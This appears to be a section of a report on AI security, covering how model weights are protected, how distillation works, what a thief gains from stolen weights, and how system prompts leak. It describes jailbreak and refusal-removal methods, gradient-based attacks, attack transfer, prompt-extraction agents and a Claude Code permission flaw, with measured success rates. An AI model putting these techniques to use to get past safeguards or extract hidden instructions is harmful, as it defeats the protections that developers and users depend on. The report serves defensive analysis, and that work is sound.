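Least privilege applies to weights much as it does to an agent's tools. Most people who work on a model need its answers, or need to adjust it in standard ways, but don't need to read the whole file. A developer can therefore place a narrow software interface between its staff and the weights. RAND's benchmark for SL3 requires an interface that makes copying difficult, and calls for more than one person to authorise sensitive interactions. The SL5 draft applies the same principle to programs, allowing only specifically approved code to run in an enclave.

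This works only if the developer knows where every copy is, so RAND treats gathering the weights on a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls. It also requires that the people who keep their access be trustworthy. A two-person rule stops one dishonest employee but not two who cooperate. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and list this as an open question.

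RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts that number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The number matters less with a good interface, because an engineer who can only submit approved jobs through it poses less risk than one who can open the weights file.

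### Limits on outgoing data

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, while its answers are short. A cap on the rate at which data can leave the building therefore makes copying slow even for an intruder whom nobody has noticed. If the weights occupy *W* bytes and the cap is *r* bytes per second, copying them takes at least

*T* = *W* / *r*

seconds. Take a hypothetical model of 2 terabytes. At 1 megabyte per second the theft would last about 23 days, and at 10 kilobytes per second more than six years. The limit does not depend on anyone recognising the traffic as suspicious, which is its chief attraction.

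Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. A research model with a few hundred users can meet that condition, but a popular public service may not. If the hypothetical model produced a million tokens per second across all customers, at about four bytes per token, it would send out 4 megabytes per second, which would add up to the size of its own weights in under six days. A thief who took over only 1% of that channel would need about 19 months to copy the weights. That delay is still useful, but the cap alone would no longer rule out the theft. The arithmetic also assumes that the thief cannot compress the weights much first.

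RAND found heated disagreement about this safeguard too. Some experts considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate users. The SL5 draft suggests reducing the necessary traffic, for example by removing a model's reasoning from its responses before they leave the enclave. The rule on physical media complicates training one model across several sites, which normally requires the sites to exchange large amounts of data constantly. The draft acknowledges that such training may be infeasible under the cap. The cap applies only to the cable, so drives carried out of the building need their own guards and procedures.

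### Encryption in use and hardware attestation

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Someone who controls the machine at that moment could read them from its memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the hardware, which the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next strategic step for securing weights, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

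By March 2026 commercial chips had some of the necessary features. Thiergart and colleagues found that memory isolation in Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia's AI chips, still depends on a protected area of the computer's main processor, so a flaw there could expose the weights. Commercial designs are also not meant to stop physical attacks. They do not prevent an attacker from leaking data by combining several operations that are each authorised. An operator's permission check has the same weakness when it approves calls one at a time.

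Encryption in use requires whoever holds the decryption key to decide which machines may have it. Hardware attestation provides evidence for that decision. A chip uses a secret key built in during manufacture to sign a measurement (in effect a fingerprint) of the software it is running. A remote server can check the signature and the fingerprint before releasing anything.

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard built on this idea. It is meant for developers who send weights to customers' own data centres, where a contract would otherwise be their only protection. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the process. The weights arrive encrypted, and the customer's workload asks a key broker, a separate server, for a single-use challenge. The hardware then produces signed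 evidence that ties the challenge to the running software and to a temporary key for the reply. The broker checks the signatures, their certificates and any revocations, and confirms that the evidence is fresh. If everything meets the developer's conditions, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only this workload can open. The developer can withdraw access later, but this would not recover weights already extracted.

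There is little evidence so far that the system works. The public demonstration runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying tests check the protocol's logic against synthetic certificates but skip the cryptographic verification of AI chips. OPAQUE reports that it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. A developer would still have to test the hardware it planned to use.

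Even a flawless implementation depends on the chip's key staying secret. An attacker who extracts the key can sign false evidence with signatures that look genuine, and researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips. OPAQUE acknowledges this problem and does not claim to have solved it. The risk is greatest in the setting the standard serves, because the customer whom the developer distrusts has the machine in its own building.

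Attestation also doesn't restrict what an approved customer does with the model's outputs. The customer can run the model on the required hardware and software, record the outputs, and train another model on them.

### Distillation and the agencies' warning

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes contentious when a company distils a competitor's model without permission.

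On 8 September 2026 the NSA, with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), released an advisory accusing AI companies based in China of systematically distilling American models. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the advisory alleges that the six have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as writing that such campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to its use to extract restricted capabilities on an industrial scale.

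Just Security traces the accusation to 2024, when Microsoft's researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar accusations in early 2026, and the White House followed in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, believes these campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

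The alleged volume of text is not enough to determine how much the student models gained from it. Ten billion tokens would be roughly 40 gigabytes, far less than the 10 terabytes or more of training data that RAND mentions as a rumour for GPT-4. But a strong model's answers on chosen subjects may well teach more per token than text collected from the web, so the comparison does not refute the agencies.

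People on both sides of the security debate often call this theft. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, speaks of "theft via distillation", and RAND includes mimicry among the risks to weights. For the security of agents the distinction matters, because a distiller does not obtain the weights. The process starts with a set of prompts *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, to which the teacher returns answers *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ. The distiller then adjusts the student's own weights *v* to make those answers as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

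*L*(*v*) = −Σ log *q*ᵥ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

where *q*ᵥ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. The teacher's weights do not appear in the formula. They influence the result only through the answers.

The imitation is approximate for several reasons. The prompts cover a tiny part of what anyone might ask, and *L* does not constrain the student elsewhere. Each recorded answer is also only one sample from the many the teacher could give. If the teacher would comply with a borderline request one time in ten, a single recorded refusal does not show that. The student may also have a different size or architecture, and may lack the capacity to reproduce everything in its training data. When the answers come from another company's product, they reflect that product's system prompt as well as its weights, so the student learns to imitate their combined effect.

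A student model could match its teacher on every possible prompt and still have different weights. In a simple neural network layer with 1,000 interchangeable units, someone could reorder the units, together with their connections, without changing any output. The number of possible orderings has 2,568 digits, and no one can tell from the outputs which one the teacher uses. RAND lists model extraction, which means attempting to reconstruct a model's parameters from its responses, as a separate kind of attack. Its experts agreed that it was highly uncertain how feasible any of the AI-specific attacks were.

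A distilled imitation would be less reliable than a true copy for an attacker who wants to predict how a deployed agent will react to an unusual document. The imitation has learned the original model's common behaviour best, but an attack often depends on rare cases.

None of the safeguards for stored weights prevents distillation, because distillation uses the teacher model's answers, which are meant to be sent to users. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes limits on the number of queries per credential and monitoring for malicious ones. Both are harder to get right than restricting access to a file, because each query may be one that a paying customer is entitled to make. The provider has to recognise a distillation campaign from the pattern of millions of permitted requests, possibly spread over many accounts.

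## What an attacker can do with a copy of the weights

A stolen copy of the weights is the model itself, whereas a distilled model only imitates another model. An attacker with the copy can run it without the provider's controls, retrain it, test inputs on it in private, and inspect its internal computations. The attacker might do these things to misuse the copy, to predict how an agent running on the same weights will behave, or to manipulate that agent. How useful each ability is depends on the attacker's aim.

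| Gain | Misusing the copy | Predicting the deployed agent | Manipulating the deployed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running it without the provider's controls | Helps most | Makes private tests possible | No direct help |
| Retraining it | Removes refusals | Makes the copy a worse guide | Only if an operator installs the altered copy |
| Testing inputs privately | Finds inputs that get past refusals | Helps most | Helps if the input also works on the real agent |
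| Inspecting its computations | Some help | Little so far | Some help, through white-box attacks |

No theft of frontier weights has been confirmed, so the best evidence comes from open-weight models, which give researchers the same access a thief would have. These models may understate what a thief would gain from a closed one, because a developer who plans to publish weights can prepare for tampering, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. A developer who plans to keep weights secret has less reason to do this and may rely more on filters outside the model, which a stolen copy of the weights would not include.

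### Running the model without the provider's controls

A company that sells access to a closed model makes customers open accounts, limits how many requests they can send, logs those requests, and often runs separate filters on inputs and outputs. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on models whose developers publish the weights, training data and training code, and notes that rate limits, output filters and monitoring stop working once people can run a model on their own hardware. A developer that publishes a better filter cannot make anyone use it.

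Losing the filters matters most if they were blocking many harmful answers. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, tested attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that in many cases the model began to write a harmful answer, which a separate filter then blocked. Someone running GPT-5 from a copy of its weights could have read those answers.

This kind of misuse may have happened in South Korea, where attackers breached several of the largest banks within days of each other in late September and early October 2026. In a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cite public reports that the attackers used an open-source AI tool for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attackers ran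 the model locally, DeepSeek had no account to close and no record of their prompts.

Running a large model takes a lot of hardware. A hypothetical 2-terabyte model would need at least 42 graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. This would deter amateurs, but probably not the state-backed groups most able to steal weights.

For an attacker whose target is a company's agent, running the copy is only a preparation.

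### Retraining the copy to remove refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model again to remove the refusals. Zingg and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers did this cheaply. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). NIST considers GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks.

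An attacker can get past some models' safeguards with little or no retraining. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.3. The comparison doesn't show how well Claude would resist these attacks if its weights were stolen. Commercial services usually have filters outside the model, and if Claude's safeguards include such filters, a thief could run the weights without them.

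An attacker can retrain a model to make it more capable in a dangerous field, but Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that the original training limits how much it can improve. Adding a missing ability is also harder than removing a refusal, so filtering hazardous material out of the data before training is one of the few safeguards that still work after the weights are public.

Retraining a stolen copy makes it worse for predicting the deployed agent. In the notation for the agent's choice of action, *a* = *M*(*w*, *s*, *c*), retraining replaces *w* with a different *w*′, while the company's agent still runs on *w* and still refuses. A thief who wanted to study the agent would need to keep an unaltered copy.

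### Testing inputs privately and without limit

An attacker with a copy of the weights can try as many inputs as the hardware allows without the provider seeing them. The attacker can also use gradients to search for text that makes the model comply, which is impossible without the weights. Gradients indicate how a change in the input would alter the probability of a given output.

Most studies of such attacks report the attack success rate after a fixed number of queries, as if all queries cost the same. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the computing effort as well. The idea comes from older security research, which rates a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. For an attack that may take up to λ steps, they define

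*R*(λ) = the share of trials that succeed within λ steps

*C*(λ) = the average number of arithmetic operations spent per trial by then

Plotting *R* against *C* shows how quickly the risk rises as the attacker uses more compute. The researchers record the value of *C* at which *R* first reaches 50%, or infinity if it never does. They estimate the number of operations instead of timing the hardware. One pass of *L* tokens through a model with *N* weights takes about 2*NL* operations, and they add up the passes through the target and any other model that the attack or the scoring uses.

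They ran three attacks on small open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. One was a white-box attack that used gradients. The other two needed only black-box access: in one, a second model rewrote the request repeatedly, and in the other, a program inserted it into ready-made templates. The main benchmark contained 200 harmful requests. Each attack had up to ten steps, another language model judged whether it had succeeded, and the researchers repeated every test with ten random seeds. Four of the models show the pattern:

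| Model | White-box, gradients | Black-box, rewriting | Black-box, templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

The extra safety training made the 4-billion-parameter model harder to attack from outside but easier to attack with the weights. The white-box attack never reached 50% success against the original model, but it did against the safety-trained version after about 189 trillion operations. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consisted of adversarial prompts in natural language, whereas the gradient-based search often finds strings unlike anything a person would write. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it does not establish that safety training generally has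 this effect. Still, a developer who tests only from outside could mistake a model for an improvement when it is more vulnerable to someone who has stolen the weights.

The white-box attack was often the least successful of the three, and it always required a lot of computation. Against the 7-billion-parameter model, it needed about 400 trillion operations to reach 50%, compared with 39 trillion for rewriting and 23 trillion for templates. This seems to conflict with Zingg and colleagues, who conclude from earlier work that white-box attacks can outperform the best black-box ones. Both findings can hold if the advantage depends on the effort invested. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the attack for ten steps, which is short for a method that improves its text gradually, and they tested no attacks adapted to a particular defence.

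Having the weights therefore seems to help an attacker little when low-effort attacks from outside already fool the model. It should help more when the provider filters, logs and blocks those attempts. That is a reasonable inference, but the study did not test it because its models had no such protection.

Increasing model size from 0.5 to 7 billion weights raised the computation needed to reach 50% about twentyfold for the white-box attack, but less than threefold for templates, which need less computation to begin with. Even so, a white-box run over all 200 requests took only 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card, or roughly one to three minutes per request. A model with a hundred times as many weights in use would need about a hundred times as many operations per token, but anyone who can run the model could still manage that.

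These experiments measured whether a model would write harmful text, not whether an agent would make a harmful tool call, so the percentages may not apply to agents. Private testing still works on agents, because a thief can observe the copy's tool calls as easily as its answers.

### Inspecting the model's internal computations

Someone with the weights can also record the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output. So far, even skilled attackers can predict an agent's behaviour only poorly from these numbers. Zingg and colleagues write that, unlike a program's code, a model's weights have no clear link in meaning to its behaviour. Researchers can build detectors for particular weaknesses, but they can't give a general account of how the model will respond.

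Work on backdoors illustrates how hard it is to find hidden behaviour by inspecting a model. Zingg and colleagues report that detectors can be effective whether they use the weights or only the model's outputs, but that they often fail when the poisoned model misbehaves without a trigger phrase. There is also a theoretical proof that somebody could plant a backdoor that even a person with full access to the weights could not detect. If defenders cannot rule out hidden behaviour by inspecting a model, attackers presumably cannot find every exploitable habit that way either. They can predict the model's behaviour more reliably by running the copy many times and counting the results.

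Researchers inspecting models' internals have still learned some useful things, for instance that the mechanism behind refusals is largely the same across languages. Such findings could help an attacker suppress refusals in a copy, although retraining already does that cheaply. For manipulating a deployed agent, access to the internals helps mainly by making gradient-based attacks possible.

### What defenders gain, and why flaws are hard to patch

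Open weights give defenders the same access. According to Zingg and colleagues, researchers learned much of what they know about language models' vulnerabilities by studying open-weight models, and have applied it to closed ones. Users can scan an open-weight model for known weaknesses before they adopt it. They can also be sure they are running the model they tested, whereas customers of a closed model have to trust the provider on this.

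Public scrutiny helps open-source software because somebody who finds a bug can usually fix it. Zingg and colleagues argue that language models lack this advantage. A software patch typically changes a few lines of code and reaches users through an established update channel, but a flaw in a model has no specific location to patch. Training the model out of bad behaviour is unreliable and sometimes just makes the behaviour harder to detect. Retraining from scratch is the only sure way to remove a particular vulnerability, and it is too expensive to do for each one discovered. Even a retrained model can produce unsafe outputs that nobody anticipated.

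A patch for an open-weight model has to reach people who run it offline, and may not fit a version they have modified. Attackers have the most reason to avoid it. A company can protect itself by patching its own web server, but the victim of an attack planned with a jailbroken model (one tricked into ignoring its refusal training) has no patch to install, and the attacker can keep using the old version. Finding a vulnerability also depends largely on how much computing someone will pay for, and the attacker may be willing to pay more. Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness currently favours the attacker.

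The argument is convincing for misuse of the copy but weaker for attacks on a company's agent. The company is the potential victim of those attacks, so it has a strong reason to update the agent, and it decides which model the agent runs. It can switch to another model, or keep the same one and block the harmful call at the tool boundary. Either change makes the attacker's copy an outdated guide to the agent.

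But switching may be slow. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, though it could replace most of its other Chinese models more easily, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). During those six months, anyone could keep testing attacks on the same public weights.

### Attacks that transfer from one model to another

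An attacker with an exact copy of the deployed model can practise on the same weights they plan to attack. Many attackers will have only a related model, such as an older version or a smaller open-weight model from the same developer. They then depend on transfer, which occurs when an input found by working on one model also succeeds against another.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this with the white-box attack. They optimised text on Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, where the attack succeeded 99% of the time, and then tried it on Qwen3 with 8 billion, an open-weight model that stood in for a closed one. There it succeeded 15% of the time. The rate rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, never reaching 50%, so further work on the small model helped little. The paper is inconsistent about which model the text was optimised on. Its description of the method names Tulu 3, an 8-billion-weight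 model from another family, but the results and their discussion consistently name the small Qwen model.

This was a fairly favourable case for the attacker. Both models come from Alibaba's Qwen line, and no outside filter protected the target. Against commercial models, Lian and colleagues obtained these success rates:

| Target | Seven earlier methods | Two variants of their own method |
|---|---|---|
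| GPT-4.1 | 4% to 43% | 44% and 47% |
| GPT-5 | 0% for all seven | 1.67% and 18.67% |

The method succeeded 99.71% of the time on average across 26 open-weight models, so the drop to 18.67% is large, but some of it comes from the external filters rather than the model. The figures for GPT-4.1 show that a closed model is not automatically resistant. Both models are now old, and neither result shows how well an attack would transfer to their successors.

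The comparison does not isolate the value of having weights, because some of the earlier methods don't need them. The rewriting attack that Ehghaghi and colleagues also used is one such method, and it succeeded against GPT-4.1 41% of the time. The gradient-based attack, transferred from a different model, succeeded 31% of the time. At least on GPT-4.1, having another model's weights gave the attacker no advantage over repeated black-box attempts.

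Zingg and colleagues cite studies in which attacks transferred even between unrelated models, and they warn that publishing one model's weights could make other models less safe. Transfer clearly happens, but an attacker can't count on it. An attack with a 15% success rate across many harmful requests may work nearly every time for some requests and never for others, rather than having a 15% chance on each attempt, so repeating it may not help. The levelling off that Ehghaghi and colleagues observed would fit this.

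None of these experiments covers a thief who has the exact weights behind a commercial agent. Differences between models would not hinder such a thief, but the private copy would still differ from the real agent in other ways.

### What the copy lacks

To predict the agent's next action, a thief needs the weights *w*, the system prompt *s* and the working context *c*. A copy of the weights supplies only *w*, so the thief has to guess the other two. The thief can therefore compute only *M*(*w*, *s*′, *c*′), the model's behaviour under the guessed prompt *s*′ and context *c*′.

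A copy of the model behind the hypothetical office assistant described earlier does not include the files it sends, the list of colleagues, the mail tool or the token that authorises sending. The thief can write imitation tools, invent some documents and look for text that makes the copy send a file to the wrong person. But the real assistant will read that text alongside an employee's request, earlier messages and search results that the thief has never seen, and any of these could change what it does. A leaked system prompt would give the thief *s*, but *c* would still differ from one task to the next.

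The copy normally contains no company records either, unless the company fine-tuned the model on them. Zingg and colleagues report that tests for whether a particular text was in the training data work poorly on general models and better on fine-tuned ones. These tests are only slightly stronger with the weights than with black-box access. A company that trains a model on confidential records should still treat the weights as confidential.

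Random sampling adds uncertainty even if the thief guesses the prompt and context exactly. Suppose a document misleads the copy in 300 of 1,000 private runs. The thief can estimate the chance of success at 30%, with a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

The attacker can therefore use private runs to estimate the document's chance of success quite precisely, but cannot predict whether it will work when sent once to the real assistant, where it still has a 70% chance of failing. Similarly, most of the success rates reported by Ehghaghi and colleagues varied by no more than two or three percentage points over ten random seeds, but those rates are averages over many requests and cannot be used to predict the outcome of a single attempt.

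Sampling therefore gives limited protection. An attacker who can try many times, or target many companies, can do well with a 30% chance of success. Sampling does cause some attempts on the real agent to fail, and those failures can leave traces in the operator's logs.

Changes of version are a greater obstacle, because they can make the estimate wrong. Zingg and colleagues point out that the provider of a closed model can replace or change it without customers noticing, and a thief might not notice either. Even further training of the same model can greatly change how well an attack works. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked four successive versions of an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 family. The white-box attack succeeded 100%, 31%, 52% and 54% of the time, and templates succeeded 100%, 50%, 67% and 90% of the time. The researchers attacked each version separately, so these numbers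 do not measure transfer, but they show that a new version can be more or less resistant than the last. A thief who rehearses on old weights could therefore overestimate or underestimate the chance of success against the current model.

### Agents built on open-weight models

If a company builds its agent on an open-weight model, an attacker can download the weights rather than steal them. The joint House report found that American companies, from startups to large corporations, are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. In a seven-month investigation, the committees examined three companies in detail: Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that the companies used the models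 for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS reports that these models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and the company's assistant, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Three companies are too few to show how common this is across the economy, and the committees say that much of the use is hard to track. Sales figures would not include Airbnb's or DoorDash's use, because neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything.

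An agent built on an American open-weight model is as exposed to an attacker who wants white-box access as one built on a Chinese model, though the committees are mainly worried about the models' Chinese origin. Running the model on the company's own servers keeps customer data away from the developer, but the weights are still public.

An attacker still has to find out which model an agent runs on. The House report notes that companies can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. This makes the attacker's work harder, but customers also can't tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. According to Smalley, one of the report's 12 recommendations is an AI bill of materials, a list of the models that a product contains. Such a list would help companies find and replace a flawed model. If they published it, attackers could also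 use it to learn which model to download, but keeping a model's identity secret is a weak defence anyway.

Customisation offers somewhat more protection. Airbnb's versions of Qwen started from public weights, but its changes are private, so a person who downloads the original has a model similar to the deployed one, not an exact copy. Attacks might transfer well between the two because they share most of their training. But the Tulu 3 results suggest that later training can substantially change a model's resistance to attack, and an attacker could not tell in advance whether that resistance had increased or decreased.

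Open distribution also gives attackers a way to get retrained weights into a deployed agent. An attacker can alter a popular model and offer it for download under its original name on a website that looks genuine. A company that installs it by mistake will run its agent on the altered weights. Zingg and colleagues note that users can detect the swap by comparing the file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) with the one the developer published, but that not everyone knows to do this or does it routinely.

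## How system prompts leak and how leakage is measured

A thief who already has the weights can usually obtain the system prompt more easily than the working context, because the prompt changes little from one task to the next. Security researchers call recovering a hidden prompt from a running model "system-prompt extraction". The term covers both exact copies and summaries of the prompt's meaning, and studies that count these differently reach very different conclusions about how badly prompts leak.

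### Four routes to a system prompt

The model may disclose its system prompt in its output. Only its training and any instruction to keep the prompt secret discourage this. The research in *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) began when the researchers asked Claude Code for its system prompt and it complied. Its subagents (helper agents with narrower jobs) refused at first but later disclosed their prompts to the main agent. The five prompts totalled 6,973 tokens.

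An outsider can also infer a prompt from ordinary answers, even if the model never quotes it. If a shop's assistant always replies in the same format and never discusses competitors, its prompt probably contains rules requiring both. Researchers have built programs that reconstruct a likely prompt from a set of answers. As with distillation, the result won't reflect a rule that didn't affect any of those answers.

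Sometimes the client software on the user's machine contains the system prompt, so people can read it without questioning the model. This is true of both Codex and Claude Code. The company Piebald AI extracted Claude Code's prompts from the package that Anthropic distributes.

Finally, the developer may publish the prompt, as xAI has done for Grok and OpenAI for Codex. Researchers can then compare extracted prompts with the published text.

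Leaked prompts also circulate in public collections. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes some of its test material from three of these. A leaked copy can go out of date without notice, because an operator can rewrite its prompt at any time.

### The Claude Code leak of March 2026

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm, a registry for distributing software. The package normally contains compressed code that is hard to read, but this version also included a source map, a debugging file that links compressed code to the original. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that the source map exposed 512,000 lines of readable code in 1,906 files. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, announced the discovery on X, and copies spread within hours.

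Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that Anthropic called the leak of Claude Code's source code "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The company said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Roy Paz at the security company LayerX thought somebody had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025.

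Anthropic then sent a copyright notice to GitHub, which hosted many of the copies, and GitHub briefly removed more than 8,000 of them. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company had meant to target one repository and the copies made from it. That repository belonged to a network connected to Anthropic's own public repository, so the notice affected more repositories than intended, and Anthropic withdrew it for the others. By then programmers had rewritten the tool in other programming languages.

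The leaked code was the harness, which included instructions to the model, the complete permission logic, the checks that Claude Code runs on shell commands, and 44 switches for unreleased features. In the notation used earlier, the leak exposed *s* and the check *G*, but not the weights *w*.

This made little difference for the prompts, since anyone could already extract their text from the ordinary package. The exposure of the permission logic was more serious, because the ordinary package contained it only in a form that was much harder to understand.

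Publishing a sound permission rule does not weaken it, but readable code makes mistakes easier to find. Within days of the source leak, the security company Adversa AI reported that Claude Code sometimes asked the user for approval when it should have enforced a deny rule. IT Brief New Zealand's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (2026) attributes the discovery to researchers who examined the leaked source. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) supports that account by quoting a programmer's comment from the affected code.

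The leak therefore led to the discovery of a documented flaw, although it did not create the flaw. It also helped defenders, because Anthropic has since shipped a fix, according to VPN Central's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains*. In Adversa's tests, the model itself refused some obviously malicious commands. But the flaw was in the enforcement code, and Adversa warned that a better disguised injection might get past the model too. SecurityWeek describes what an attacker could have done with the flaw but reports no attack on a user.

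Other findings are contested. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code Critical vulnerability* describes a review that began within hours of the leak and confirmed three command-injection flaws, in which a program passes unchecked text to the operating system as a command. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists one of them in *CVE-2026-35022 Detail*, with the label "Disputed" and a severity of 9.3 out of 10, a score from the security company VulnCheck. According to Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* (2026), Anthropic closed two of the three reports as "Informative", a label for reports that a company does not think need a fix. An attacker needs some influence over the program's authentication settings to use the listed flaw, which may explain the disagreement.

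### Forty-one extractions and what they measured

Zheng and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether models themselves disclose their system prompts. Their agent, JustAsk, tries to extract prompts with only black-box access. It chooses among 28 predefined kinds of approach and learns which ones work on each target in at most 20 attempts. In January 2026 the researchers ran it on 41 models: 12 closed, 23 open-weight and 6 community modifications. They report that it succeeded on all 41, with a single question for 33 models and a conversation of several turns for the other eight.

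The researchers did not know what most of the prompts contained, so they judged success by whether a model's answers agreed with each other. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of 3,072 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two texts *X* and *Y* with lists *u* and *v*, the similarity is

sim(*X*, *Y*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The researchers compared answers to the same approach, then answers to different approaches, and averaged the two results into a consistency score. A score of at least 0.7 counted as a successful extraction.

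They chose that threshold after looking at how the scores were distributed, and the headline result depends heavily on it. A threshold of 0.75 would count 37 of the 41 models as successes, 0.80 would count 30, and 0.85 would count 19 (46.3%). The records are also unclear, because the caption to the full results mentions same-approach scores for only 2 models and cross-approach scores for 32, while the table gives both for all 41.

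Zheng and colleagues also graded the quality of what they recovered. Only Grok, 2% of the sample, gave the actual text. Another 29% gave a detailed account with specific rules and priorities. The remaining 68% gave a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless, which the paper calls weak semantic extractions.

Those general guidelines show that answers can agree without being accurate. In the paper's worked example, one answer describes an assistant from "Company Y" that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest and declines harmful requests. A second answer makes the same points in different words. Their similarity is 0.891, which passes easily, but either could describe almost any commercial assistant. A model that gives the same bland description every time will score well whether or not the description matches its instructions.

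The researchers concede that the score measures agreement when a target has no public prompt. But they report that consistency and similarity to the true prompt rose together in controlled runs, with a correlation of 0.94. Every model in those runs had been given a known prompt, so the runs cannot show how the score behaves when the prompt is missing.

Comparisons with known text are better evidence. The paper reports these similarities:

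| Target | Similarity | Where the reference text came from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one subagent | 0.94 | The distributed package |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.89 | xAI's own publication |
| Gemini CLI | 0.872 | Open-source code |
| Perplexity Sonar | 0.680 | Not explained |
| Codex CLI | 0.671 | Open-source code |
| Copilot CLI | 0.669 | Not explained |
| Cursor | 0.621 | Not explained |

The last five are the production assistants, with an average of 0.703. If the researchers had applied their 0.7 threshold to similarity with the real prompt, only Gemini CLI of the five would have passed. The extraction of Codex's prompt reached just 0.671, and an attacker would get a much more accurate copy by downloading it, since OpenAI publishes the text.

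System prompts can be extracted to some degree, and it doesn't always take much skill. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known system prompt, a plain request scored 0.801. JustAsk scored 0.756 with three attempts and 0.889 with ten.

### Whether there was a prompt to extract

Zheng and colleagues reached the 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models through one interface. A system prompt normally belongs to a product, and someone who calls a model directly usually supplies their own or uses none. The provider might add hidden text, but Zheng and colleagues don't show that this happened for most of the 41. Grok is the clearest exception, because its answer closely matched the prompt that xAI had published.

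A model with no system prompt will still answer a question about its instructions by describing the behaviour its training produced, so the answer reflects *w*, not *s*. Most of the extractions were general guidelines, as one would expect if there was no system prompt to extract.

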